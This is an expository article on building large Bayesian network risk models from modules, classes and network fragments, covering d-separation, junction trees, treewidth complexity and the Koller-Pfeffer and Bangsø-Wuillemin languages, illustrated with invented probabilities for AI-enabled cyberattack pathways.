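# Object-oriented and modular construction of large Bayesian network risk models

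## Bayesian networks and why large ones are hard to build

A Bayesian network models an uncertain situation as a graph. Its nodes are uncertain variables, its arrows show which variables depend directly on which, and each node has a table of probabilities. Judea Pearl formalised the method in the 1980s, and analysts have since used it to diagnose diseases, detect faults, and study ship collisions and accidents that spread between units of a chemical plant. Its use for risks from advanced AI is recent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) recommended Bayesian networks for estimating how close an AI system comes to an intolerable level of cyber risk.

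Small networks are easy to draw and quick to run. A model of AI risk is unlikely to stay small, because it has to cover many risk pathways (chains of events and conditions that lead from a hazard to a harm), and the pathways share causes. Software engineers manage large programs by splitting them into modules that they can write and repair separately. Since the 1990s researchers have tried the same with Bayesian networks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, lists among its open questions how far modellers can build AI risk models from shared structures or reusable components.

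### Nodes, arrows and tables

A small example from AI-enabled phishing has three variables: how autonomous an AI model is (A), how far attackers can scale up their attacks (S), and whether the volume of phishing surges (V). Jackson and colleagues use the influence of model autonomy on attack scalability as their example of an arrow. Adding V gives a chain, A → S → V. Each variable has two states, and all the numbers that follow are invented.

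Autonomy has no parents (no arrows lead into it), so it needs only one probability, say a 0.3 chance of being high. Scalability has one parent, autonomy, so it needs a probability for each state of autonomy. Its chance of being high is 0.8 if autonomy is high and 0.2 if autonomy is low. These two numbers form its conditional probability table. The table for a surge gives a probability of 0.6 if scalability is high and 0.1 if scalability is low.

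Together the tables fix the joint distribution, the probability of every combination of states:

P(A, S, V) = P(A) × P(S | A) × P(V | S)

The chance that all three are high is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144. In general, the joint distribution is the product, over all nodes, of each node's probability given its parents. An analyst can use it to calculate the probability of any node given the states of any others. Here, the overall chance of a surge is 0.29, and if a surge occurs, the probability that autonomy is high rises from 0.3 to about 0.52.

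The three tables hold five numbers, whereas a full list of the eight combinations would need seven. The saving is small here but grows rapidly with the number of variables. Thirty binary variables have more than a billion combinations, but a network over them needs at most 240 numbers if no node has more than three parents.

The saving depends on the assumption that autonomy affects phishing volume only through scalability, which the modeller makes by leaving out an arrow from A to V. If autonomous models also raise the volume by some other route, the graph is wrong, and changing the numbers in the existing tables generally will not fix it.

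### d-separation

To split a network, a modeller needs to know which parts can affect which, and d-separation is the test for this. It rests on the three ways two arrows can meet at a middle node. *Building large-scale Bayesian networks* (Neil, Fenton and Nielson, 2000) describes these as the main guidance available for drawing sensible graphs.

The phishing chain is a serial connection. Evidence about autonomy changes the probability of a surge until the analyst learns the state of scalability. The path is then blocked, and further evidence about autonomy no longer changes that probability.

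In a diverging connection, one cause has two effects. For example, a workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues notes that an AI model that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for evading detection. A network can represent this by making general capability the parent of both skills. If capability is equally likely to be high or low, and each skill is present with probability 0.8 when capability is high and 0.2 when it is low, then each skill has an overall probability of 0.5. The probability of having both is 0.34, but a modeller who treated the skills as independent would calculate 0.25. Observing the level of capability blocks the path between the skills, so learning about one no longer changes the probability of the other. According to the same paper, most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified.

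Converging connections behave the opposite way. Suppose that heavy losses occur whenever attackers have either large scale or expert-quality messages, and that each has an independent probability of 0.3. Before anyone knows whether heavy losses have occurred, learning about message quality does not change the probability of large scale. Once heavy losses are observed, that probability rises to 0.59. Learning that the messages were expert-quality then returns it to 0.3, because message quality already accounts for the losses. Observing the middle node therefore opens the path, and observing one of its consequences can open it too.

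In a larger graph, a path is blocked if it passes through an observed node in a serial or diverging connection, or through a converging node when neither that node nor any of its descendants has been observed. Two sets of variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked, and they are then independent whatever probabilities are in the tables. Modular construction depends on this property, because if a few variables d-separate one part of a network from the rest, a team working on that part needs to consider only those few variables besides the part itself. Classes with defined interfaces are based on this principle.

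Neil and colleagues consider applying the test by hand reasonable only for small graphs. They warn that experts do not easily think in terms of conditional dependence.

### Junction trees and the cost of exact calculation

Observing one node can change the probabilities at any other node that is not d-separated from it. Summing the joint distribution entry by entry would give the correct probabilities but would take far too long, so most software converts the network into a junction tree.

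The conversion starts by linking every pair of nodes that share a child and dropping the arrowheads. The software then adds links until every loop of four or more nodes has a link across it. In the resulting graph it finds the cliques, the largest groups in which every node links directly to every other, and joins them into a tree. All calculation then happens inside cliques, and neighbouring cliques exchange only summaries of the variables they share. The phishing chain has two cliques, {A, S} and {S, V}, which share S. The example of losses has one clique containing all three variables, because scale and message quality share a child.

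A clique of k binary variables needs a table with 2^k entries, so ten variables need 1,024 entries and thirty need more than a billion. The total computation is the sum of the computation for each clique, so the largest clique dominates. Treewidth is the size of that clique minus one, when the added links are chosen to keep it as small as possible. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) explains that the running time is exponential in the treewidth but only linear in the size of the network. Inference in a chain of 100 binary nodes is therefore fast, because it needs only 99 tables of four entries each, while the joint distribution has about 10^30 combinations.

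Practitioners commonly turn this into a rule of thumb that no node should have many parents. The rule helps because a node and its parents always end up together in a clique, but it does not guarantee small cliques. In a 20-by-20 grid of nodes, with arrows running right and down, no node has more than two parents, yet the largest clique has at least 21 members and its table has more than two million entries. Many small modules with many cross-links could produce the same effect. Finding the best junction tree is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, although the software has to convert a given graph only once.

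*Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) reports that no known exact method avoids the exponential growth, and that networks with very high treewidth are usually the hardest for approximate methods too. In 2010, Kwisthout and colleagues proved that no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time (time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size) if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. That hypothesis states that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, requires exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false, so this theorem no longer rules out such an algorithm.

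A similar result survives the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, showed that low treewidth is the only restriction on a graph's shape that can guarantee fast exact calculation. They assumed a close relative of P ≠ NP and a conjecture about graphs, though they didn't need the conjecture for graphs that can be drawn without crossing lines. They used the Exponential Time Hypothesis only to sharpen their bounds. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that P versus NP remains open. The refutation also doesn't give modellers a faster method. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes everything that fits in a computer's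 memory.

### How probability tables grow

Someone also has to supply the probabilities for each node. A binary node with n binary parents needs one probability for each combination of its parents' states, or 2^n in total. Two parents require 4 probabilities, five require 32, and ten require 1,024. At one minute per probability, an expert would need about 17 hours to fill in the table for the ten-parent node, and many of its rows would describe situations that nobody has ever seen.

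Variables with more states need more probabilities. Jackson and colleagues' variable for the increase in AI-enabled phishing, for example, has four states. If it had five parents with four states each, it would need 3 × 4^5 = 3,072 probabilities.

Putting a node with many parents inside a module does not shorten its probability table, but restructuring the network can. If ten binary parents fall into two groups of five, and a new binary variable summarises each group, the three tables need 32 + 32 + 4 = 68 probabilities. This requires the further assumption that each group affects the node only through its summary. Whether that is true depends on the system being modelled.

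Elicitation, the structured questioning of experts for such numbers, has a mixed record on large networks. Neil and colleagues call it infeasible for graphs with many combinations of many-valued nodes, but they also cite Hailfinder, a weather-forecasting network, as a very positive experience. Less evidence is available about AI risk than about weather. Jackson and colleagues warn that fine detail can create a false sense of accuracy, and participants in the workshop they describe doubted that the available data justified much added complexity.

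### The trouble with copying

Large risk models use the same fragments in several places. For example, the pathways for ransomware, espionage and sabotage might all include a fragment that covers how an attacker first gets into a company's systems. In a flat network, which is written out node by node, the builder can reuse that fragment only by copying it.

Koller and Pfeffer (1997), in *Object-Oriented Bayesian Networks*, compared building large Bayesian networks to programming with logic circuits. A circuit designer who has only gates and wires cannot define an operation once and call it by name, and must wire the same gates again for each use. Programming languages solved this problem long ago, but Bayesian networks still had it. Koller and Pfeffer noted that when the original network fragment changes, the engineer must update by hand every model that reused it.

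Suppose that a new AI model makes initial access much easier, and the team updates only two of the three copies. The network still runs without an error, because every table is still valid, with rows that add up to one. But the ransomware and espionage pathways now use one estimate of initial access and the sabotage pathway uses another, so any comparison of sabotage with the other two partly reflects the missed update. This mistake becomes more likely with more copies and more people maintaining them.

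### Four meanings of "tractable"

A claim that a method keeps large networks tractable may refer to building, calculating with, checking or revising them. Evidence that the method helps with one of these tasks does not show that it helps with the others.

Building a Bayesian network means choosing its graph and filling in its probability tables. Neil and colleagues, who built networks for clients and sold software for this work, found in 2000 that running a network was "relatively painless", but that its graph and tables were still hard to produce. Even the direction of an arrow can be confusing. Cold weather makes a hand at the window cold, so the arrow runs from weather to hand, but someone who infers the weather from the hand is tempted to draw it the other way. With two nodes, both versions are mathematically equivalent, but mixing the two conventions in a large network makes the graph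 hard to interpret.

Junction tree algorithms use cliques of variables to calculate probabilities in a Bayesian network. Their speed is easy to measure, but it has no bearing on whether the answers are right.

Checking a network is very difficult for AI risk because no objective datasets exist for intolerable risks. Jackson and colleagues propose adapting a set of validity tests from earlier work on expert-built networks. The tests cover whether the structure agrees with known attack sequences, whether important variables are missing, and whether the outputs change with the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. The workshop paper adds partial validation, in which researchers compare one component with a controlled study, for example of how much an AI model helps novice hackers. A module is a natural unit for such a check, but the combined estimate can be wrong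 even when every part is correct. In the earlier example of malware and evasion, the probability of 0.5 for each skill was right, but the estimate for both together was wrong because the link between them was missing.

Revising a Bayesian network means changing its graph or probability tables, whereas recording an observation only updates the probabilities computed from them. Jackson and colleagues stress that the structure needs regular review as well as the numbers. Workshop participants generally thought a fixed schedule was not enough on its own and wanted revisions to follow substantive events, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. For a modular network, the practical test is how many parts a team must reopen to make such a revision.

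Several kinds of evidence bear on modular construction, and they support different conclusions. A theorem holds for every network that meets its assumptions, but it cannot show that a real risk meets them or that teams of experts will agree on module boundaries. Practitioners' accounts, such as those on idioms (reusable graph patterns for common types of reasoning), show that skilled people found a method workable. Those people had often invented the method, and they rarely rebuilt the same model without it. Experiments can make that comparison, but their results are limited by the networks and participants they use. Reports on large models describe what a team managed to build and maintain, usually without a non-modular version for comparison. The first quantitative models of AI risk are closest in subject to the question, but the catastrophes they concern have not happened, so nobody can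 yet check their forecasts against outcomes.

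## Formal results on classes and interfaces

Koller and Pfeffer proposed defining each repeated part of a network once, as a class, instead of copying it. A model can contain any number of instances of a class, and each instance connects to the rest of the model only through its interface, a short list of input and output variables. A network built from classes, their instances and the links between them is called an object-oriented Bayesian network. Koller and Pfeffer proved that such a network always defines a single probability distribution, that interfaces separate the inside of each module from everything else, and that the total amount of computation is a sum over modules. The last result needs the most careful interpretation, because a single densely connected module can account for most of the computation.

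### Objects, attributes and classes

A simple object in this language is an ordinary variable with its conditional probability table. A complex object is a group of other objects. Its input attributes bring in values from outside, and its output attributes are variables that the rest of the model can use as parents. No arrow can run directly from its encapsulated attributes to anything outside the object.

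Koller and Pfeffer's main example is a car. The owner is an input because the owner influences the car's condition. The encapsulated attributes include age, mileage, engine and brakes. The outputs are current value, maximum speed, braking power and steering safety. The engine is also a complex object, with reliability and power as outputs, so objects can contain other objects.

A complex object behaves like one large conditional probability table. It maps each combination of input values to a probability distribution over everything inside the object. Koller and Pfeffer call this mapping a stochastic function and build it from smaller ones. Each object contains an acyclic graph whose nodes are its attributes, and each attribute has its own stochastic function. For the simplest attributes, this function is an ordinary conditional probability table.

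A class is a definition of this kind that is not yet tied to a particular object. Two objects of the class "car" have the same graph and tables. An output can feed an input only if both have the same type, meaning the same set of possible values. No class can contain itself, even through a chain of other classes, so the nesting always ends. The top-level object, called Situation, has no inputs. In Koller and Pfeffer's model of a road accident, it contains a driver, a car, the weather, a road and four simple variables.

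### Two pathways from one class

For example, a class called "pathway" could represent one way of attacking a company. Its input is the attacker's capability, its output is whether the attack succeeds, and it encapsulates two steps that must both succeed. The steps are independent given the attacker's capability. The probabilities are again invented.

| | Capability high | Capability low |
|---|---|---|
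| Step 1 succeeds | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Step 2 succeeds | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pathway succeeds | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The Situation object contains a capability node, which is high with probability 0.3, and two instances of the class, A and B. Both take their input from that one capability node. Situation also contains a variable called "breach", which is true if at least one pathway succeeds. The results are:

- One given pathway succeeds: 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074
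- Both succeed: 0.3 × 0.20² + 0.7 × 0.02² = 0.0123
- At least one succeeds: 0.074 + 0.074 − 0.0123 = 0.136
- B succeeds, given that A has succeeded: 0.0123 / 0.074 = 0.166

Learning that pathway A succeeded more than doubles the probability that pathway B succeeds, because it raises the probability that the attacker is highly capable from 0.3 to 0.81. An analyst who treated the pathways as independent would put the probability of both succeeding at 0.0055, less than half the correct figure.

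Suppose new test results lead the team to raise the second step's probability under high capability from 0.4 to 0.6. The team edits one number in the class. Each pathway now succeeds with probability 0.104, the probability of a breach rises to 0.181, and the probability of B given A rises to 0.262. In a flat network the team would need to edit two tables. If the team missed the table for B, the model would give 0.104 for A, 0.074 for B and 0.160 for a breach.

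The class also reduces the work of elicitation. Experts supply five numbers, one for capability and four for the steps, however many pathways there are, whereas a flat network with ten pathways would contain 41. This reduction relies on the substantive assumption that every instance of a class has identical tables, which Langseth and Nielsen (2003), in *Fusion of Domain Knowledge with Data for Structural Learning*, call the OO assumption. Ransomware and espionage may well share a first step, but the formalism cannot establish that their probabilities are equal.

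### Unrolling into a flat network

Software can replace each instance with its contents, and repeat this until only ordinary variables remain. The example expands into eight nodes: capability, breach, and three for each of the two pathways (two steps and a success node).

Koller and Pfeffer proved in Theorem 2.15 that an object-oriented network specifies exactly one probability distribution over everything in the Situation object. The proof works from the bottom up. An ordinary table is already a stochastic function. If every attribute of an object has a stochastic function, the product rule for Bayesian networks combines them into one for the object. Because no class contains itself, the argument eventually reaches Situation, which has no inputs, so its stochastic function is a distribution.

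They also proved, as Theorem 3.3, that the unrolled network is a valid Bayesian network with the same distribution over the simple variables. Object-oriented networks can therefore express only what flat ones can. Because the distributions match, a team can check its software by unrolling its model, running it in any standard program and comparing the answers. Agreement would show that the software handles the modules correctly, but not whether the classes describe real attacks.

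Encapsulation restricts which arrows a model can contain, but an analyst can still ask for the probability of any internal variable or enter an observation of it. One of Koller and Pfeffer's sample queries uses the location of the road, which is encapsulated in the road object.

### The interface as a barrier

Lemma 3.5 connects encapsulation to d-separation. A module imports an outside variable if something inside the module depends on that variable, and it exports an inside variable if something outside depends on that variable. The lemma states that once the values of all imported and exported variables are known, the variables defined inside the module are independent of all others in the network.

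This holds because any path from the inside to the outside must cross the boundary along some arrow. That arrow starts at an exported variable if it points outwards and at an imported variable if it points inwards. Either way, the path includes an arrow pointing away from that variable, so the variable is not a converging node on the path, and observing it blocks the path.

In the example, pathway A imports capability and exports success. If an analyst knows that capability is high and that A failed, learning which of A's steps failed does not change any probability for B. If the analyst did not know capability, it would, because failure at the easier step is stronger evidence of a weak attacker.

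The lemma implies that the team maintaining pathway A can split a step in two, add variables or reorganise the graph, and these edits will affect the rest of the model only if they change the probability of success at some level of capability. This holds because the language forbids arrows that bypass the interface. If a real influence bypasses the interface, the lemma still holds for the model, but the model is wrong.

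### Passing messages between modules

Because of this separation, software can calculate inside each module and exchange only summaries. The simplest way is to build one junction tree per object and join neighbouring trees through a clique that contains the whole interface, but an interface with many variables produces a very large clique. Koller and Pfeffer therefore turned to multiply sectioned Bayesian networks, a framework by Xiang, Poole and Beddoes.

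A multiply sectioned network is a set of overlapping subnets. Xiang (1995), in *Optimization of Inter-Subnet Belief Updating in Multiply Sectioned Bayesian Networks*, requires that two neighbouring subnets, considered on their own, be independent given the variables they share. The subnets must also form a tree, so that information can travel between any two of them by only one route.

Koller and Pfeffer showed that every object-oriented network translates into this form. Each object gets a subnet containing the object's simple variables, its interface and the interfaces of the objects directly inside it. The subnets form a tree that matches the nesting of the objects. Information passes between two objects at the same level only through the object that contains them, even if they share a variable. In the accident model, for instance, the weather and the road share a wetness variable, and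 updates to it pass through the Situation object.

For example, each of the two pathways has a subnet containing capability, the two steps and success. The Situation subnet contains capability, the two success variables and breach. An analyst might learn that pathway A's first step succeeded without learning whether the attack did.

1. The software enters the observation in A's subnet and sums over the steps. This leaves a table with four entries: 0.20 for success and 0.30 for failure if capability is high, and 0.02 and 0.18 if it is low.
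2. It passes the table to the Situation subnet and combines it with the prior probability of capability. High capability gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and low capability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the probability of high capability rises to 0.52.
3. It passes the new probability of capability to B's subnet, where the probability of success rises from 0.074 to 0.113.

No table in this calculation contains the internal steps of both pathways.

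When two subnets share many variables, a single message about all of them may be too large. *Exploring Localization in Bayesian Networks for Large Expert Systems*, an early paper on the framework, describes linkages, which are channels that connect cliques in one junction tree to cliques in the next. Each linkage carries only some of the shared variables. In *Inference in Multiply Sectioned Bayesian Networks with Extended Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation*, Xiang and Jensen (1999) therefore split a message into submessages, one for each linkage. For example, a single message about ten shared binary variables would need a table of 1,024 entries. If one of the variables separates the other nine into groups of five and four in both subnets, two linkages with 64 and 32 entries are enough. If the shared variables all depend on one another, they cannot be divided this way, and the full table is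 needed.

### What the calculation costs

The total computation required for inference is proportional to the sum of the computation required for each object (Theorem 3.7). If every object stays below a fixed size and complexity, doubling the number of objects roughly doubles the computation. However, the computation for each object is exponential in the size of the largest clique in its junction tree.

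Koller and Pfeffer believed that large cliques would be rare if the objects mirrored the natural divisions of the domain, but they did not prove this or report measured running times. Their expectation fails if, for example, the Situation object contains 30 pathways and the breach variable has all 30 success variables as parents. Each pathway is tiny, but the Situation object has a clique of 31 variables, and its table has more than two billion entries.

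The modeller can solve the problem in this case by combining the pathways one at a time, with one variable for whether either of the first two pathways succeeds, another for whether that variable is true or the third pathway succeeds, and so on. The final variable has the same meaning as breach, and no clique needs more than four variables. The improvement comes entirely from how the top level combines the outputs of the unchanged modules, and a team working on one pathway would have no reason to examine that level.

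Repeated classes reduce the computation further. Before anyone enters an observation, the table that a pathway passes upwards depends only on its class, so the software can compute it once and use it for all 30 instances, including any objects nested inside them. Messages in the other direction usually differ between instances, so reuse alone might at best halve the work. Koller and Pfeffer avoid much of the remaining work by leaving the inside of an instance out of date until someone asks about it or enters evidence there.

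The same approach helps an analyst who works on one module for a while, because several observations about pathway A can stay in A's subnet until the analyst turns to another part of the model. However, neighbouring junction trees have to fit together at their shared variables, so the tree for a module can be larger than the best tree for that module alone.

### Inheritance and levels of detail

Many pathways will be similar but not identical, which modellers can define as subclasses. A modeller names a parent class and lists the differences, and the subclass inherits everything else. An "insider pathway" might replace only the table for the first step, since an insider already has access to the company's systems. When the team raises the second step's probability in the parent class, the change also applies to the insider pathway.

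This works only for tables that the subclass inherits unchanged. If the insider pathway had its own table for the second step, the edit to the parent would not change it, and somebody would have to decide whether the new evidence applies to insiders too. Each such table has to be reviewed separately, as a copy would be.

Koller and Pfeffer require that an instance of a subclass be usable wherever an instance of the parent class could be used. The subclass must have all the parent's outputs, and those outputs cannot depend on inputs that the parent lacks. New outputs can depend on new inputs. In one of their examples, commuter road is a subclass of road with an extra output, traffic, that depends on the time of day. An existing model built with ordinary roads does not use the traffic output, so a commuter road can replace an ordinary road in it without the time of day being supplied. A class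 can have only one parent, which avoids conflicts between two inherited definitions.

They also use the hierarchy to vary the level of detail. "Iconizing" an object replaces it with a version that has no internal variables but the same probabilities at its interface. For the original pathway class, this icon consists of two numbers, 0.20 and 0.02. An analyst could run a large risk model mostly on icons and open only the pathway under discussion. Opening it would not change any result outside it.

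### Bangsø and Wuillemin's variant

In 2000 Bangsø and Wuillemin published another version of the language, designed for top-down modelling, in which a modeller lays out the outermost class first and refines the modules inside it later. Langseth and Nielsen describe it in detail, using a farm as an example. A class for a generic cow has the cow's mother and food as inputs, milk and meat production as outputs, and metabolism as an internal node. Milk cows and meat cows are subclasses, and a class for the whole stock contains two instances of each.

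The most visible difference is in the inputs. In Koller and Pfeffer's language, an input is a parameter that receives the value of a variable outside the object. In Bangsø and Wuillemin's, it is a reference to an outside node, and the modeller draws a double arrow, called a reference link, to show which node it stands for. Unrolling merges all the nodes that a chain of reference links connects. The two versions have the same mathematical meaning here, but the links make it easy to see in a diagram that two modules refer to the same variable.

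The more important difference is that Koller and Pfeffer require a source for every input, whereas Bangsø and Wuillemin give each input a default potential, a stored probability distribution that applies whenever no reference link is present. With 0.3 as the default for high capability, a team could run the pathway class by itself, obtain 0.074 and test the class before the rest of the model existed. Defaults also allow a simpler rule for subclasses. A subclass need only contain all the nodes of its parent class, because any additional inputs can use their defaults.

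Langseth and Nielsen also rebuilt an existing 27-node network for car insurance claims from six classes: insurance, theft, accident, car, car owner and driver. For example, the value of the car is an output of the car class and an input of the theft class. Unrolling their version gives back the original network. Each class occurs only once, so the classes make the network better organised but are not reused within it. This shows that an existing, realistic network can be divided into classes, though Langseth and Nielsen were experts in the method.

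Both versions fix the set of objects in advance. Koller and Pfeffer named this as a limitation of their language: a model cannot express uncertainty about how many passengers a car has, and a modeller would need a different model for each number. Risk models have the same difficulty with an unknown number of attackers. (Methods that assemble a network from fragments for each new case approach the problem differently.)

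Change over time is also awkward to model in the 1997 language. If attackers and defenders respond to each other every month and each side is one object, arrows run both ways between the two objects and form a cycle. The language forbids this, even though no single variable influences its own past. Koller and Pfeffer considered putting the whole state of the system at each moment in one object, but found this inelegant and inefficient because it breaks up the natural modules. Bangsø and Wuillemin's version has a notation for such sequences. It uses one class for the first moment and a second class, linked to its previous state, for every later moment. Within each moment, the modeller can still use instances of other classes.

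### Changes inside a class and changes to its interface

Raising a probability in the pathway class took one edit and required no decision by anyone working on other parts of the model. The same is true of adding a third step or replacing the internal graph, as long as the inputs and outputs keep their meaning and possible values. Results elsewhere in the model will change, as they should, but no table or link outside the class needs editing.

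Suppose the team instead changes the interface by making the second step also depend on the company's defences, which are equally likely to be strong or weak. If capability is high, the step succeeds with probability 0.6 against weak defences and 0.2 against strong ones. If capability is low, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.05. These average to the old values of 0.4 and 0.1, so each pathway still succeeds with probability 0.074.

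The class now has a second input, which someone has to connect for every instance. To do this, they must know whether both pathways meet the same defences, and the team that wrote the class cannot settle that by examining one pathway. If the defences are the same, both instances should refer to one defence node. The probability that both attacks succeed is then 0.0154, and the probability of B given A is 0.207. If the defences are separate and independent, the figures are the original 0.0123 and 0.166.

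Under Koller and Pfeffer's rules, the model is incomplete until every instance has a source for the new input, whereas under Bangsø and Wuillemin's, an unconnected instance takes its default distribution and the model runs. The default is convenient during construction, but it amounts to assuming that the pathways face independent defences. The results for single pathways would not reveal this assumption, because they are 0.074 with or without it.

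A change to the states of a shared variable spreads even further. If the team splits capability into low, medium and high, it must revise the tables of every class that depends on capability. For an evolving subject such as AI risk, the value of modularity therefore depends on how many revisions stay inside classes. The theorems show that these internal changes are safe for the rest of the model, but not how common they will be.

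### Complexity limits

Any flat network is also an object-oriented network with all its variables directly inside the Situation object, so the limits on inference in flat networks also apply to object-oriented ones. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a 1996 proof by Roth that approximate inference is also NP-hard. Some variants are #P-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems of counting solutions.

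Limiting modules to a few variables helps only if those variables have few states. Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022), in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, showed that inference is complete for a probabilistic counterpart of W[1] when its difficulty is classified by the number of variables alone. W[1] is a standard class of problems that researchers expect to stay hard even when the chosen measure, here the number of variables, is small.

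Kwisthout and colleagues derived their 2010 theorem on treewidth from constraint satisfaction, the problem of assigning values to variables so that every pair of related variables has a permitted combination. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Marx had proved that the exponent of the input size in the running time for this problem must grow almost in proportion to the treewidth, even if the running time also includes an arbitrary factor that depends only on the graph.

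Kwisthout and colleagues then translated each constraint problem into a Bayesian network. Every variable becomes a node, every constraint becomes a true-or-false node with two parents, and a series of "and" nodes checks that all constraints hold. The last of these nodes has a non-zero probability of being true exactly when the problem has a solution. They placed the "and" nodes so that the treewidth grew by at most a constant. A sufficiently fast inference algorithm would therefore solve constraint problems faster than Marx's bound allows.

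OpenAI's refutation of October 2026 is an algorithm that decides 3-SAT with n variables in time that grows roughly as 2^(n log log n / √(log n)), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains an independent refutation. The translation by Kwisthout and colleagues doesn't use the hypothesis and remains correct, but Marx's bound assumes it. As Fortnow points out, the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false. However, they now need other support.

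Much of what matters to a modeller does not depend on the hypothesis. Theorem 3.7 is unaffected, and no algorithm is fast on all networks if P ≠ NP. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' main theorem, that only low treewidth can guarantee fast calculation, also still holds. It relied on a conjecture about graphs that Chekuri and Chuzhoy have since proved, so its one remaining assumption is the close relative of P ≠ NP.

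Chandrasekaran and colleagues also proved a sharper bound that did assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. For graphs that can be drawn without crossing lines, the exponent of the running time had to grow at least as the square root of the treewidth. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) offer a way to recover such bounds by assuming the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 instead. That hypothesis rules out an exponent such as n^0.99 for 3-SAT but permits the slightly smaller saving of the new algorithms. Many old bounds then survive with a slightly lower power. For treewidth k, their method should give an exponent of at least about k^0.49 instead of √k, provided the hypothesis also holds for algorithms tailored to each input size, which the original proof allowed.

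An even tighter bound is available from another assumption. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, starts from the premise that no algorithm can find k mutually linked nodes in a graph in time that is a fixed power of the graph's size, multiplied by some factor that depends only on k. Among the bounds that this premise supports is one for independent set, the problem of finding the largest set of nodes with no links between them. On graphs of treewidth t, no algorithm can reduce the exponential factor from 2^t to one whose exponent grows more slowly than t. (A technical condition is that one can compute how large t must be for a given saving to appear.)

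Molter's bound can be extended to Bayesian networks, which Molter does not discuss, with a short construction. Each node of the graph becomes a binary variable, "in" or "out", with very high prior odds of "in". Each link becomes a child variable that is true unless both its parents are "in", and all these children are observed to be true. The "in" nodes must then form a set with no links between them, and with high enough prior odds, the size of the largest such set can be calculated from the probability of the observation. The new variables do not raise the treewidth if it was at least two. An inference method that substantially beat the junction tree's exponential growth on binary networks would therefore also beat Molter's bound.

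Even in a modular risk model, clique size determines how much computation inference requires. The graph alone determines clique size, so a team can check the effect of a new interface variable before asking experts for any probabilities.

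## Formal results on assembling networks from fragments

A modeller can use a class any number of times in an object-oriented network, but has to fix the number of instances before running the network. This is a problem when the number and type of actors change from case to case, though not in medical diagnosis, where every patient has the same list of possible diseases and symptoms and only the observations differ. *Network Fragments* (Laskey and Mahoney, 1997) proposed storing small pieces of network in a library and having software assemble them into a new network for each case. If the library meets certain conditions, the assembled network gives the same answer as the whole library would. The conditions are hardest to meet when nobody knows which actors exist, and the correct network is then usually too large to run.

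### Unknown numbers of actors

In Laskey and Mahoney's main example, a military analyst receives a report of a radar signal typical of an SA6 missile battery. An earlier image shows an unidentified unit in the same area, and a similar radar signal came from a different spot several hours ago. The new signal may come from the unidentified unit, from the battery that sent the earlier signal if it has moved, or from a battery that nobody has seen yet. The number of batteries in the model depends on which of these is true, and so does the list of variables, because a unit without a radar has no radar mode.

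A company that monitors its computer network for attacks by AI agents has the same difficulty. Three alerts in one night could come from one agent, from three, or from two, with three ways to divide the alerts between them. Drawing a separate Bayesian network for each number of attackers does not help much. Da Costa and Laskey make this point in *Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks Without Multi-Tears* with a Star Trek example, in which even a crew with a Bayesian network for every possible number of approaching starships would not know which one to use.

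### What a fragment contains

A network fragment is a small graph of resident and input variables. The fragment supplies the probabilities for its resident variables. Input variables influence the resident ones but get their probabilities from other fragments. Each variable has identifying attributes, which are placeholders for the things it refers to. For example, "Breach (company, month)" becomes a specific variable once the software fills in a company and a month.

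Suppose two teams study how companies suffer breaches. One writes a fragment in which a phishing campaign can cause a breach, and the other writes one in which an exploit (an attack on a software flaw) can. Breach is resident in both fragments, but neither contains the variable's full probability table. Combining the fragments therefore requires an influence combination rule, which computes the table from their separate contributions.

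Some fragments apply only under a particular hypothesis. For example, a fragment about the underlying model is relevant if an intruder is an AI agent, while a fragment about working hours may be relevant if the intruder is human. Laskey and Mahoney call these hypothesis-conditioned fragments. Together they must cover every possible state of the hypothesis, and a variable that does not exist under a given state takes the value "not applicable" there.

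In *Representing and Combining Partially Specified CPTs*, Mahoney and Laskey (1999) applied a similar idea to the rows of a single probability table. For example, a military unit may avoid moving when aircraft could photograph it or when the roads are dangerous, so several combinations of wind, rain and time of day lead to the same behaviour. An expert can state one distribution for all of those combinations. Each piece of the table covers different rows, so no row can receive two conflicting distributions.

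### Combining fragments step by step

An analyst might ask for the probability of a breach at company K in March. The software then works through four steps.

1. It retrieves every fragment in which breach is resident and whose conditions fit the case.
2. It fills in K and March throughout each fragment, so that the phishing campaign, the exploit attack and the breach all concern the same company and month.
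3. It merges variables that have the same name and attributes. The two copies of breach become one node with two parents. If a parent has no probabilities yet, the software retrieves the fragment in which that parent is resident and repeats the process.
4. It applies the combination rule to compute the table for breach.

The order in which the software combines the fragments does not affect the result. The software reports an error if the merged graph contains a cycle or if the fragments do not meet the requirements of the combination rule. These checks cover only the form of the model, so they cannot detect that a team has left out a cause or misjudged a probability.

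Any ordinary Bayesian network can be written as fragments, one for each variable, and combining them returns the original network, so for a fixed model, fragments are only a different way of storing it.

### Noisy-OR

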